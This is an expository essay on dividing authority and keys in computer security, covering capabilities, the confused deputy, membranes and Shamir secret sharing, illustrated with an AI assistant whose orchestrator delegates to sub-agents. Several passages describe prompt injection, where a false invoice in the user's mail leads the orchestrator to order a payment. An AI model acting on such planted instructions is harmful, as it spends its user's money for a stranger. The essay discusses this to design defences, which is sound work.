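# Splitting Authority Across Many Keys When One Controller Holds the Root

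## Permission, authority and the party who holds the root

In computer security, splitting authority means arranging a system so that no single key, account or program can do everything. A company may require two officers to approve a large transfer, and a phone may let a weather app see the user's location and nothing else. Both arrangements limit the harm from a theft, a mistake or a bad actor. In many systems, though, one party can still do everything, such as an administrator who can reset any password, a firm that keeps all the pieces of a divided key, or a program that issues tokens to its own helpers. How much splitting authority helps in such a system depends on what goes wrong. Describing this precisely requires a few terms, several of which date from the 1960s and 1970s.

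A token is data that a program presents to show that it may do something. The enforcement point is the component that checks the token and allows or refuses the request. A capability is an unforgeable token or reference that both names a resource and permits its holder to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it an "unforgeable ticket"; Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had described the underlying design ten years earlier. In a system built wholly on capabilities, a user needs only a capability to a file to use it, and cannot even refer to the file without one.

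### Least privilege and least authority

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. An accident or error then does less damage. Privileged programs also interact less, so unintended uses of a privilege are rarer, and there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The military "need-to-know" rule applies the same idea to people.

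The paper left some doubt about what counts as a privilege. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation at Johns Hopkins University, distinguished two things the word can cover. Permission is what a party may do directly, under its own rights. Authority is everything the party can bring about, either directly or through other programs and people that act for it. Miller's example is /etc/passwd, the file where Unix systems list user accounts. Alice has permission to write to it and Bob does not. But Bob has permission to send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although an auditor will not find his name on its list of permitted writers.

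Miller thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle meant "least permission" or "least authority", and he considered the difference enormous. Bob passes a test of least permission because he only has the right to talk to Alice, but he fails a test of least authority if his job has nothing to do with user accounts, which he can affect through Alice. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* points out that many modern discussions still conflate the two.

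One reason for the confusion may be that permissions are so much easier to count. Anyone can read the current permissions off the system. What Bob will eventually be able to bring about depends on the behaviour of Alice and of every other program on a path between him and the file, and nobody can compute that in general. Miller's way round the difficulty was to compute something larger. If the analyst assumes that every program passes along all the access it can, the result is a bound that is easy to calculate and safe: when it shows no path from Bob to the file, there is none. It also condemns many harmless arrangements. An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave (that Alice's code, say, accepts only changes to Bob's own entry) can draw the bound tighter. Treating each quantity as a set of pairs of a party and a resource, the order is:

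current permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ bound from known behaviour ⊆ bound from connections alone

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, which the dissertation had defined informally. When authority is split, a list of what each piece is permitted to do gives only a lower estimate of what its holder can achieve.

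How little authority a program can manage with also depends on its design. Miller compared two Unix commands that copy a file. The command cp receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must already have the right to open any file the user might name. The command cat, used with redirection, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, one for reading and one for writing, and needs no other access to the file system. (On an ordinary Unix system both run with all of the user's authority anyway, as does a game of solitaire, which needs little more than a window and a place to save the score.)

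### The confused deputy

The standard example of misused authority comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how the company kept a compiler, the program that translates users' code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there named STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

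The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user who had learned the name gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had its license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

*Capabilities* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, observes that the user had, in Miller's terms, authority to write to BILL without permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license, and no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. He found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all names in SYSX, because some users had legitimate reasons to use files there, and a check for BILL alone would leave other sensitive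 files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

A capability both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability, for STAT. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for BILL could not pass BILL as the output file.

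Authority is ambient when a program only has to name a resource and an action, and the system then looks for anything in the program's identity or role that permits the action. The compiler's license worked this way, and the operating system applied it to a request the staff had never meant it to cover.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal version with four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a consequence. These conditions fit the loss of BILL, but read literally, they also fit the harmless entry in STAT, which ordinary users had no right to write and which every run of the compiler produced. The definition therefore needs to include the trick. Deputies exist to do things their clients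 cannot do themselves, and the trouble starts when a deputy uses a right for a purpose other than the one it was granted for.

### The root and its controller

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to establish whether a user named O'Hara could access file X. One must check whether O'Hara may open the file, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may open it, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may change that list, and so on upwards. The root is at the top of this series. It is the key, account or position from which all the other keys, shares or tokens can be made, rebuilt or replaced. The controller is the person, organisation or program that can use the root.

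A controller may hold no permission on file X and still have authority over it. Miller made a similar point about ordinary company networks, where every program depends on the operating system's core, the administrator accounts and the administrators themselves. He wrote that all the authority this common base manages is vulnerable to the base's "corruption or confusion", but that distributed systems need not share such a base.

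### Ana's assistant

The rest of this discussion uses a household example. Ana uses an AI assistant, a program built on a language model that can take actions for her as well as answer questions. Her requests go to an orchestrator, a program that hands parts of them to three sub-agents. One reads her mail, another writes to her calendar, and the third pays bills of up to $200. Each sub-agent has a token for its own task, and the enforcement points at the mail service, the calendar and the bank reject any request its token doesn't cover.

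Suppose the company behind the assistant keeps Ana's master login on its servers, where the orchestrator uses it to issue the three tokens and replace them when they expire. This login is the root. Ana can use it too, but she is the person the arrangement should protect, so "the controller" here means the orchestrator and the company that runs it.

The example is plausible. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes support agents that are allowed to both read email and refund payments. Issuing separate tokens also seems worthwhile on its face. Giving every agent the user's full access is easier, but *CAPMAS* (2026) objects that this breaks least privilege and exposes the system to the model's errors and to flaws in the agents' design.

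Miller's distinction between permission and authority already matters at this scale. The mail sub-agent has permission only to read, but if the orchestrator orders payments based on what the sub-agent reports, the sub-agent has some authority over Ana's money. Many online services also send password-reset links by mail. If the link for the master login arrives in that same mailbox, anyone who steals the reading token may have a path to the root. The $200 limit applies to each payment, so $1,000 can leave the account in five payments unless the bank keeps a running total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this as a gap in established delegation mechanisms, which do not make a delegate's rights depend on what the delegate has already done.

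### Dividing a key and dividing authority

Each of Ana's tokens works alone and grants part of the total authority. If the three tokens permit the sets of actions A₁, A₂ and A₃, a thief with the first two can do everything in A₁ ∪ A₂, and possibly more, because one token may help its holder get around the limits of another.

A key can instead be divided into pieces called shares, which are useless until enough of them are combined. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme is the best-known way to do this. The threshold is the number of shares or signers needed to use the key. If the threshold is three out of five, a thief with two shares can do nothing with them until he gets a third, which lets him do whatever the key permits. Ana could use both methods by dividing the master login's key into shares and issuing narrow tokens from it.

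The two methods match two separate principles in the 1975 paper. Dividing authority applies least privilege. Dividing a key applies what Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege, an idea they credited to Roger Needham. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it, provided that different programs, organisations or individuals are responsible for the two keys. A bank customer who keeps both keys to a deposit box on one ring loses this protection, because anyone who takes the ring has both keys.

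Adding more agents does not by itself achieve either kind of splitting. For any given outcome, *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring about the outcome but could not if any member were removed. If Ana adds a second bill payer with the same token as the first, she replicates authority, because either agent can then pay a bill alone. Requiring both to sign would separate that authority instead. In her present set-up, the bill payer is a coalition of one for a $150 payment. The orchestrator is another, because it can issue itself a payment token.

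### Five failure cases

Whether a split reduces risk depends on which part of the system fails and how. Five cases cover the ground.

| Failure case | In Ana's assistant | The question |
|---|---|---|
| One part compromised | A thief obtains the mail sub-agent's token, or one share of a divided key. | How much can the thief do with that part, counting what other programs do in response to it? |
| Several parts compromised | A thief obtains the mail token and the payment token, or two shares. | Do the parts together allow something that none allows alone, and how likely are they to fail together? |
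| Controller compromised | An attacker takes over the orchestrator and with it the master login. | Do limits on the parts still restrain someone who can issue new parts? |
| Controller dishonest | The company uses the master login for its own ends, with no break-in. | Can anything stop, or at least expose, a party that holds the root by right? |
| Controller deceived | A false invoice in Ana's mail causes the orchestrator to order a payment. | Which limits hold when an honest controller gives the harmful order itself? |

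The last three cases all involve a harmful act backed by the root, but they call for different defences. After a break-in, the company has every reason to help. Once it notices, it can replace the login, cancel the tokens and tell Ana. A dishonest company could take the same steps but doesn't want to, and the records that might show the misuse probably belong to it.

Deception differs from both because nobody steals anything. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly separates deception from token theft and from the compromise of a sub-agent, because the agent has valid authority and only the use is wrong. The deceptive text may come from a stranger who plants instructions in material the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. It may also come from the agent's own user. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to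 the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a case very close to Ana's. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent presents a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call.

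## How a capability is narrowed, and what its creator keeps

Ana's orchestrator can do everything her three sub-agents can do, because it holds the login their tokens come from. Working out what each of the four programs can reach requires a model of how access spreads between them, such as the object-capability model, which grew out of Dennis and Van Horn's design.

In this model a program consists of objects, each with code and a private store of references to other objects. A reference identifies one object and lets the holder send it messages. An object can affect the rest of the system only by sending messages through the references it holds. Miller pointed out that an object-oriented language needs only a few restrictions to fit the model. Code must not be able to forge a reference out of a number, look inside another object's private store, or leave references in global variables for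 other code to find.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

Suppose the question is whether an object B could come to hold a reference to another object, C. The model allows four ways.

1. Initial conditions: B already holds the reference when the analysis starts.
2. Parenthood: B creates C, and at that moment B holds the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: an object A, which already has a reference to C, creates B with that reference built in.
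4. Introduction: A has references to both B and C, and sends B a message containing the reference to C.

Introduction requires A to have a reference to B as well as one to C, so an object can pass its access only to objects it can already reach. Miller's summary is that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, neither group will ever affect the other, whatever code they contain. If a single object joins them, everything that passes between the groups depends on how that object behaves. (The model covers only messages. Programs on one machine can also leak information in other ways, such as through the time an operation takes, and the model leaves these out.)

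Passing references narrows only the receiver's authority. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) also uses the comparison of cp and cat, in which cat needs so little access because the shell opens the two files for it. The shell can still open any file the user can.

### Facets, forwarders and membranes

A bare reference gives full and permanent use of the object it points to. A program that wants to grant less creates a new object to stand in front of the original, and hands over a reference to the new object instead. Suppose the orchestrator has a reference to Ana's mailbox, which has functions for reading, sending and deleting mail. It can give the mail sub-agent a read-only facet, an object that offers only the first of these:

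```
function readOnly(mailbox):
    return new object:
        read(id): return a copy of mailbox.read(id)
```

The sub-agent cannot send or delete anything, because the facet has no function for either. It cannot reach the mailbox directly, because the reference to the mailbox is in the facet's private store. Without the copy, the facet might return the mailbox's own record of a message, which the sub-agent could then alter.

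A revocable forwarder, also known as a caretaker, limits how long the access lasts. David Redell described the idea in 1974.

```
function revocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = new object:
        on any message:
            if enabled, send it to target and return the answer
            otherwise, refuse
    revoke = function: enabled = false
    return forwarder, revoke
```

The orchestrator gives the sub-agent the forwarder and keeps the revoke function. A forwarder placed in front of a read-only facet gives temporary permission to read.

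A forwarder protects only what passes through it. Suppose the mailbox has a function that opens a folder and returns the folder as an object. The sub-agent asks for the "Bills" folder through the forwarder and receives a direct reference to it. When the orchestrator later revokes the forwarder, the sub-agent can no longer use the mailbox but can still use the folder. A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every reference that crosses it:

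```
function membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data, return x
        return new object:
            on any message:
                if not enabled, refuse
                wrap each argument and send the message to x
                return wrap(the answer)
    revoke = function: enabled = false
    return wrap(target), revoke
```

The folder now reaches the sub-agent inside its own wrapper. References the sub-agent sends back also get wrappers, so the two sides stay separated even if both try to connect. One switch controls all the wrappers. Plain data passes through unwrapped because nobody can revoke the sub-agent's knowledge of messages it has already read.

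These patterns are short enough to study formally. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives machine-checked specifications of the caretaker and the membrane, then uses them to verify representative programs that rely on the patterns. The programmer still has to judge whether a given facet offers the right functions for the job.

With each device, the creator keeps its original reference to the mailbox, and with a forwarder or a membrane it also keeps the switch. But it must plan for revocation before it shares access, because once it hands over a bare reference, only the new holder can drop it.

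### The dispute over delegation and revocation

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) collects and answers researchers' long-standing claims that capability systems can neither stop access from spreading nor revoke it.

On delegation, they quoted a 1997 paper on Java security by Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten, which called it a fundamental flaw that any two programs able to exchange references can share their capabilities without the system intervening. They replied that the programs must first be able to exchange references. To stop Alice's program from delegating to Bob's, the designer gives Alice no reference to Bob and makes sure no chain of other objects connects them.

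Boebert made an older, more specific argument in 1984. He imagined a system with two levels of secrecy, in which high-level programs may read low-level memory but not write to it. A low-level program stores its own write capability in low-level memory. A high-level program reads that capability and can then write secrets to the lower level. *Capability Myths Demolished* accepts that the attack works in the system Boebert described, but denies that most capability systems are like it. The attack requires that capabilities can travel wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations, so a designer can let data cross between the levels but not capabilities.

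A 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell called revocation "infeasible" in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references. "Capability Myths Demolished" answers with Redell's forwarder, an object that relays Bob's requests to a resource until the forwarder's creator disables it. The paper concedes that nobody can take the capability itself away from Bob. He keeps his reference to the forwarder, but can no longer use it to reach the resource. If he has passed the reference on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, because Bob only had access to the forwarder to pass on.

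Both replies are sound for the object-capability model, but the word "demolished" is a little strong. According to the paper, both criticisms are true of another model, in which capabilities resemble physical keys that anyone can copy and give to anyone else. Ana's tokens are closer to such keys. They are data, as signed tokens usually are, so a mail sub-agent that can send any text to the outside can also send its token. The enforcement points can still refuse a cancelled token, but withholding references will not stop a sub-agent from passing its token to others.

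Forwarders also make a system harder to audit. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. If Alice gives Bob a forwarder, the list will name the forwarder and leave out Bob. Miller and Shapiro observed in *Paradigm Regained* that good security practice is enough to make such a list useless, even without malice or accident.

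### Narrow references in JavaScript

The same patterns are now in commercial use, mainly because web applications contain so much code written by strangers. In his 2026 lecture *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, Van Cutsem cited a 2018 estimate that the average modern web application has over 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code comes from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. He also quoted GitHub's finding that published malware advisories rose by 69% in 2025. By default, each package can use whatever the whole application can use.

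His running example is an application with a message log and two untrusted modules. Alice should only write to the log, and Bob should only read it. In the first version, the application passes the whole log to both, and Bob's module can do a good deal of damage:

- It reads an API key from a file of secrets, using the file functions available to every module.
- It writes false entries to the log.
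- It deletes every entry, because the log's read function returns the actual list and not a copy.
- It replaces the log's write function with one that records nothing.
- It replaces JavaScript's built-in function for adding an item to a list, which affects the whole application.

Facets alone would not stop all five attacks. JavaScript already satisfies some of the model's assumptions, since code cannot forge references and functions can hide variables. The application has to supply the others: no shared global state that modules can alter, no way to tamper with the objects it hands out, and no powerful functions available by default. It can do this with Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language. Each module runs in a compartment with its own global variables, and the harden function freezes an object and everything attached to it. Once the log returns copies and the application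 passes a writer facet to Alice and a reader facet to Bob, all five attacks fail. A revocable forwarder can then make Bob's access temporary.

LavaMoat, a tool built on Hardened JavaScript, applies a policy to each package. In the lecture's example, Bob's policy allows him only to print messages, so he gets an error when he tries to load the file functions. The commercial users Van Cutsem listed include MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that isolates plugins this way, and the Firefox browser, which uses membranes between websites and its own privileged code.

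LavaMoat can generate its policies automatically from a package's code. A person still needs to read each generated policy, because it presumably reflects what the package uses, which may be more than it should have. Many current attacks also use install scripts, which run while a developer installs a package. A companion tool blocks these scripts unless the developer approves them. The application's main function keeps the original log and its access to the host computer throughout. Anyone who can edit the policy file can widen any package's access.

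### What each of Ana's programs can reach

The household example can be drawn as a small graph. The orchestrator has a reference to the master login and one to each of the three sub-agents. The login gives full control of the mailbox, the calendar and the bank account, and access to the account settings, where its holder can issue and replace tokens. Each sub-agent has one reference, to a narrowed version of one service. The sub-agents have no references to each other, but each can reply to the orchestrator.

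One can calculate two kinds of reach from this graph. The first follows the references outwards from each program. The second is the bound based only on connections, calculated by assuming that the orchestrator passes on anything it has.

| Program | Following its references | Assuming every program passes on all it can |
|---|---|---|
| Mail sub-agent | Read mail | Everything the login permits |
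| Calendar sub-agent | Write to the calendar | Everything the login permits |
| Bill payer | Make payments of up to $200 | Everything the login permits |
| Orchestrator | Everything the login permits | Everything the login permits |

The last column shows that the sub-agents' limits depend on the orchestrator. It can talk to all three, so it could send any of them the login or carry out whatever they ask. The narrow figures hold only if the orchestrator's code does neither.

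The tokens' effect on the orchestrator is easy to compute. Let R be the set of actions the login permits, and let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the sets the three tokens permit. Every token comes from the login, so each of these sets lies within R, and the orchestrator's reach is:

R ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ = R

Suppose the orchestrator replaces the mail token with one that covers only messages from the electricity company. A₁ becomes much smaller and R stays the same. R would not change even if the orchestrator cancelled all three tokens.

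*The Structure of Authority* describes CapDesk, an experimental desktop with the same property. When a user named Doug clicks on a spreadsheet, CapDesk gives the spreadsheet program access to only that file. Because Doug might click on any of his files, CapDesk must already have access to all of them. The paper says that the least authority CapDesk needs is all of Doug's authority.

#### Pooling

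Suppose the mail sub-agent and the bill payer can also send each other messages. They can then pool their authority without handing over their tokens, because each can do what the other asks. If both cooperate, each has authority over A₁ ∪ A₃. Together they can also do things that neither could do alone. For example, if the bank emails a confirmation code before it pays a new recipient, the bill payer can start the payment, and the mail sub-agent can read the code and send it to the bill payer, which uses it to complete the payment.

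A creator can prevent such pooling among programs it starts itself. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a customer named Cassie receives a calculator program from a manufacturer she doesn't trust. She accepts only the code and supplies all the references herself, so she can run several calculators that cannot communicate with each other unless she allows it. This does not work for a service that is already running elsewhere, because Cassie cannot know what it is connected to. Likewise, if Ana's bill payer is an outside company's agent, her orchestrator cannot know what that agent is connected to.

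Cassie can also let two programs communicate in one direction only. She creates a shared variable that holds a number, then gives one program a facet that can set it and the other a facet that can read it. Numbers pass from the first program to the second, and references pass in neither direction. Ana's mail sub-agent could send the amount of a bill to the bill payer this way, and the payer could send nothing back. The amount could still be false, and the payer might pay it.

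### Is this still least authority?

A defender would say that the principle applies to each part of a system according to its task. The orchestrator's task is to issue tokens for all of Ana's services, so it needs access to all of them, just as CapDesk needs access to all of Doug's files. Its broad authority therefore doesn't violate the principle. Most parts of a system are also not the creator. Three of the four programs in Ana's system have narrow access, and in a typical web application, hundreds of programs could have narrow access for each one with broad access.

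*The Structure of Authority* offers a way to picture the benefit. Draw a table with a row for each program and a column for each asset, and fill in a cell wherever a program has authority over an asset. Make each row as tall as the program's chance of being corrupted or confused, and each column as wide as the damage someone could do with that asset. The filled area then stands for the system's exposure to attack. Ana's table has four rows and four columns: mailbox, calendar, bank account and account settings. If every program had the full login, all 16 cells would be full. With narrow tokens, the orchestrator fills its four cells and each sub-agent fills at most one, for a total of seven or less. (This treats all rows as equally tall and all columns as equally wide, and it ignores pooling.)

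The paper argues that the savings multiply when designers apply the principle at several scales: people in an organisation, programs on a desktop, modules in a program and objects in a module. If each scale left a quarter of the area, three scales would leave 1/64. The paper admits that it has no way to measure this, and the multiplication cannot apply everywhere, because whatever hands out the authority at each scale still has a full row.

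The objection based on that row is that a system can do whatever its most powerful member can do, so the worst outcome in Ana's system is the same with or without narrow tokens. *The Structure of Authority* largely accepts this, and calls the dependence on a common base the "Achilles heel" of any centralised system. Duffy, who worked on Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system that used object capabilities throughout, similarly warned that a program with the file system's root directory can reach every file. He also found that developers tended to accumulate "big bags" of capabilities over time, so the narrow parts did not always stay narrow. The team believed the design made Midori safer but never had the chance to test it at scale.

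Keeping the creator's code small addresses part of this problem. The creator has to hold many references, but a well-written program can leave the full set to a short start-up module that loads the other modules, gives each its portion and does almost nothing else. Such a module has fewer places for a mistake than a large program that also reads mail and plans payments. A creator can also drop its own references once it has handed them out, as a system built on the seL4 kernel can do at start-up. Ana's orchestrator cannot do this in its present form because it has to replace tokens when they expire.

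The defender adds up the exposure of all the parts, while the objector looks only at the worst part. Who is right about Ana's system depends on which part fails.

Narrowing the mail sub-agent's capability limits the damage if a thief takes it over. The thief can read mail but cannot order payments directly, and the orchestrator can cancel the sub-agent's token. The orchestrator's own power does no harm here, provided the orchestrator doesn't carry out the thief's requests and no password-reset link arrives in the mailbox.

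When one thief compromises several sub-agents, narrow tokens still help, but less. A thief with the mail and payment tokens still can't reach the calendar or the account settings. But keeping the sub-agents from talking to each other no longer prevents the thief from combining their permissions, because he can carry the confirmation code from one to the other himself.

The objector is right about a compromised orchestrator. The attacker has R, can issue new tokens of any width, and controls the revoke functions that Ana would want someone else to use. Least authority can help only before the compromise, by making the orchestrator smaller or leaving attackers fewer ways to reach it.

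A dishonest company already has the access an attacker would gain by breaking in, so a smaller or better-written orchestrator does not protect against it. Forwarders could even help the company hide what it does. If it lets an advertiser read Ana's mail through a forwarder, the mail service's list of permitted readers will show the company, not the advertiser.

If the orchestrator is deceived, the result depends on which credential the payment uses. When a false invoice asks for $5,000 and the orchestrator sends the order to the bill payer, the bank refuses it because the payer's token has a $200 limit. If the orchestrator instead pays with the master login, or issues a wider token to let the payment through, the limit has no effect. A false invoice for $150 is paid in either case because it is under the limit.

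## How a key is divided into shares, and who can still use the whole key

Even with narrow tokens, Ana's master login remained whole. If the company split the login itself across servers, no single server would hold all of it. How much this protects the login depends on who creates the pieces, who stores them and who puts them back together.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With physical locks, they would need at least 462, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret it protects.

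### Dividing the number 42

A computer stores a key as a large number. Shamir's method hides that number in a line or curve and gives each participant one point on it. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three shares should recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97, so 98 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 96. Whoever makes the shares draws a slope at random from 0 to 96. If the slope is 80, the line is:

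f(x) = 42 + 80x (mod 97)

| x | 42 + 80x | Share (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 25 |
| 2 | 202 | 8 |
| 3 | 282 | 88 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. A line changes by the same amount at each step, so f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2), and participants 1 and 2 can compute 2 × 25 − 8 = 42. The other pairs use different weights. For example, participants 2 and 3 compute 3 × 8 − 2 × 88 = −152, which is also 42 modulo 97.

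Suppose a thief has only the share 25. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 25. A secret of 1 would require a slope of 24, and a secret of 42 would require a slope of 80. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. The thief therefore learns nothing about the secret from the share, however much computing power he has. He could still guess the secret with a chance of 1 in 97, which is why real keys come from a vastly larger range.

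For a threshold of k, the line becomes a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients. Any k points determine the polynomial, and so the secret, but k − 1 points are consistent with every possible secret.

### Where the whole key still exists

The person or program that makes the shares is the dealer. In the example, the dealer knows both the 42 and the 80, and so knows every share. Participants must trust the dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*). They have no way to check that the dealer has deleted these values.

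Poor randomness can expose the key even when the dealer is honest. A thief who knows that the slope is 80 needs only one share, because 25 − 80 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97. Bitcoin Wiki's *Shamir Secret Snakeoil* describes two products that failed in much this way. Armory, once a popular Bitcoin wallet, produced its coefficients by repeated hashing instead of drawing them at random. Because of this and other errors, anyone with the first share and one other could recover the key, whatever threshold the user had chosen. HTC's Exodus phone divided its owner's key among five contacts with a threshold of three, but the coefficients depended on each other, so two contacts could recover the key. In one version of the phone's software, the random number generator always started from the same value, so a single contact could recover the key.

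The whole key also exists on the device that recombines the shares. Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir noted that the device stores no secrets, so nobody needs to protect it from inspection. It still needs protection from tampering, because someone who alters it to keep the copy can sign any number of cheques once three honest executives have used it.

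Whoever administers all the places that store the shares can also get the whole key, even if they were not the dealer and nobody else has recombined it. This control can arise by accident when every server uses the same method to check who is asking, because an attacker who defeats that method can collect every share. Blockchain Commons warns against share-storage services that work this way and recommends a different method for each share, such as a phone, an email address and a visit in person. It adds that stealing the phone should not also give the thief the email address.

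A designer may even give one person the full threshold on purpose. In Shamir's example of a company with a threshold of three, the president carries three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. Any three executives can sign together, and the president can sign alone. A thief who steals the president's card therefore has the company's whole key.

### Checking and refreshing the shares

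Shamir's basic scheme gives participants no way to tell whether their shares are genuine. A dealer could hand out points that do not lie on one line, and a participant could later return a false share. Dark Crystal is a project for backing up keys by giving shares to friends. Its *Security considerations for Shamir's secret sharing* points out that an owner may be able to see that a recovery has failed without knowing whose share was responsible.

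Verifiable secret sharing solves this problem. In Paul Feldman's version, from 1987, the dealer publishes values computed from the secret and the slope with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For the example, the function can be powers of 13 modulo 389. The dealer publishes 13⁴² = 93 and 13⁸⁰ = 335. Participant 1, who has the share 25, checks that:

13²⁵ = 93 × 335 = 35 (mod 389)

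Participant 2 checks that 13⁸ = 93 × 335² = 55. If the dealer had given participant 1 the number 26 instead, the left side of participant 1's check would be 66, and participant 1 would reject the share. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret, 42, by trying all 97 possibilities. Real systems use numbers large enough that no known search is feasible.

Verification also lets owners confirm that their friends still have usable shares without rebuilding the key, which Blockchain Commons considers its main benefit for backups. It doesn't prevent the dealer from knowing the key. Dark Crystal's developers were willing to assume the dealer is honest, since the dealer is the owner and wants the recovery to work. One reader of their post recommended dropping that assumption, because an attacker could take over the owner's program and make it distribute bad shares.

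Shares also become less safe with age, because a thief who needs two of them might steal one this year and another three years later. Shamir suggested keeping the secret, drawing a new slope, and replacing all the shares, so that a thief can't combine shares from different sets. In the simplest version, a dealer has to return to do this. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995) how the participants can replace the shares themselves without ever rebuilding the key.

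Each participant draws a random line that passes through zero at x = 0 and privately sends every other participant the line's value at that participant's x. Everyone adds the values they receive, and their own line's value at their own x, to their old share. Suppose the three slopes are 30, 50 and 27, which add up to 10 modulo 97. The hidden line changes from 42 + 80x to 42 + 90x, and the new shares are 35, 28 and 21. The first two still give 2 × 35 − 28 = 42. A thief who stole 25 before the change and 28 after it gets 2 × 25 − 28 = 22 instead of 42.

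For a secret that must last five years, refreshing the shares weekly cuts the time an attacker has to break into enough servers from five years to one week. The participants must erase their old shares, because two shares from the same old edition still give 42. Herzberg and colleagues also assumed that the attacker controls fewer than half of the servers in any period, and that whoever manages the system installs the correct programs and restarts a compromised server. They called this trust in the manager minimal because the manager sees no secrets, but a dishonest manager could install a program that copies the shares.

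### Making a key without a dealer

In distributed key generation, the participants create the key together, without a dealer. Each draws a random line and sends every other participant one point on it. Suppose the three lines are 10 + 20x, 15 + 33x and 17 + 27x. Participant 1 computes 30 from their own line and receives 48 and 44 from the others. These add up to 122, so participant 1's share is 25 modulo 97, the same as before. The three lines add up to 42 + 80x, so the key is 42, but nobody has computed it. Participant 1 knows the 10 and one point on each of the other two lines, which is not enough to find the 15 or the 17.

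The participants can add Feldman's checks to this method to detect if someone sends inconsistent points. They can also calculate the matching public key, which others use to check signatures, from the published values alone.

Removing the dealer removes what *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) calls "a major single point of attack". The main drawback, according to the same paper, is that it requires more secure communication links. A dealer needs one private channel to each participant, while participants who deal to each other need a channel between every pair. Ten participants therefore need 45 channels instead of ten.

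The protocols are also harder to prove secure than the toy version suggests, because a dishonest participant may choose their contribution after learning something about the others'. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that a simple protocol by Torben Pedersen is still good enough for Schnorr signatures, the type that FROST produces. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols, describes those for discrete-log keys as particularly widespread.

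### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures let participants sign with a jointly generated key without putting it together on one device. Each participant computes part of a signature from their own share, and the parts combine into a signature by the whole key. Distributed key generation would achieve little if the participants had to assemble the key on one device to use it.

To sign a message with a key s, a Schnorr signer draws a fresh random number r and computes z = r + c × s. The number c comes from the message, the public key and a public value that commits the signer to r. Because the key is a weighted sum of shares, the signers can divide the multiplication between them. For participants 1 and 2, the weights are 2 and −1, as in the recovery of 42. Suppose c = 5, and the two signers draw the random numbers 30 and 11. Modulo 97, the calculation is:

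| | Random number | Weight × share × c | Sum sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 30 | 2 × 25 × 5 = 56 | 86 |
| Participant 2 | 11 | −1 × 8 × 5 = 57 | 68 |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 57 |

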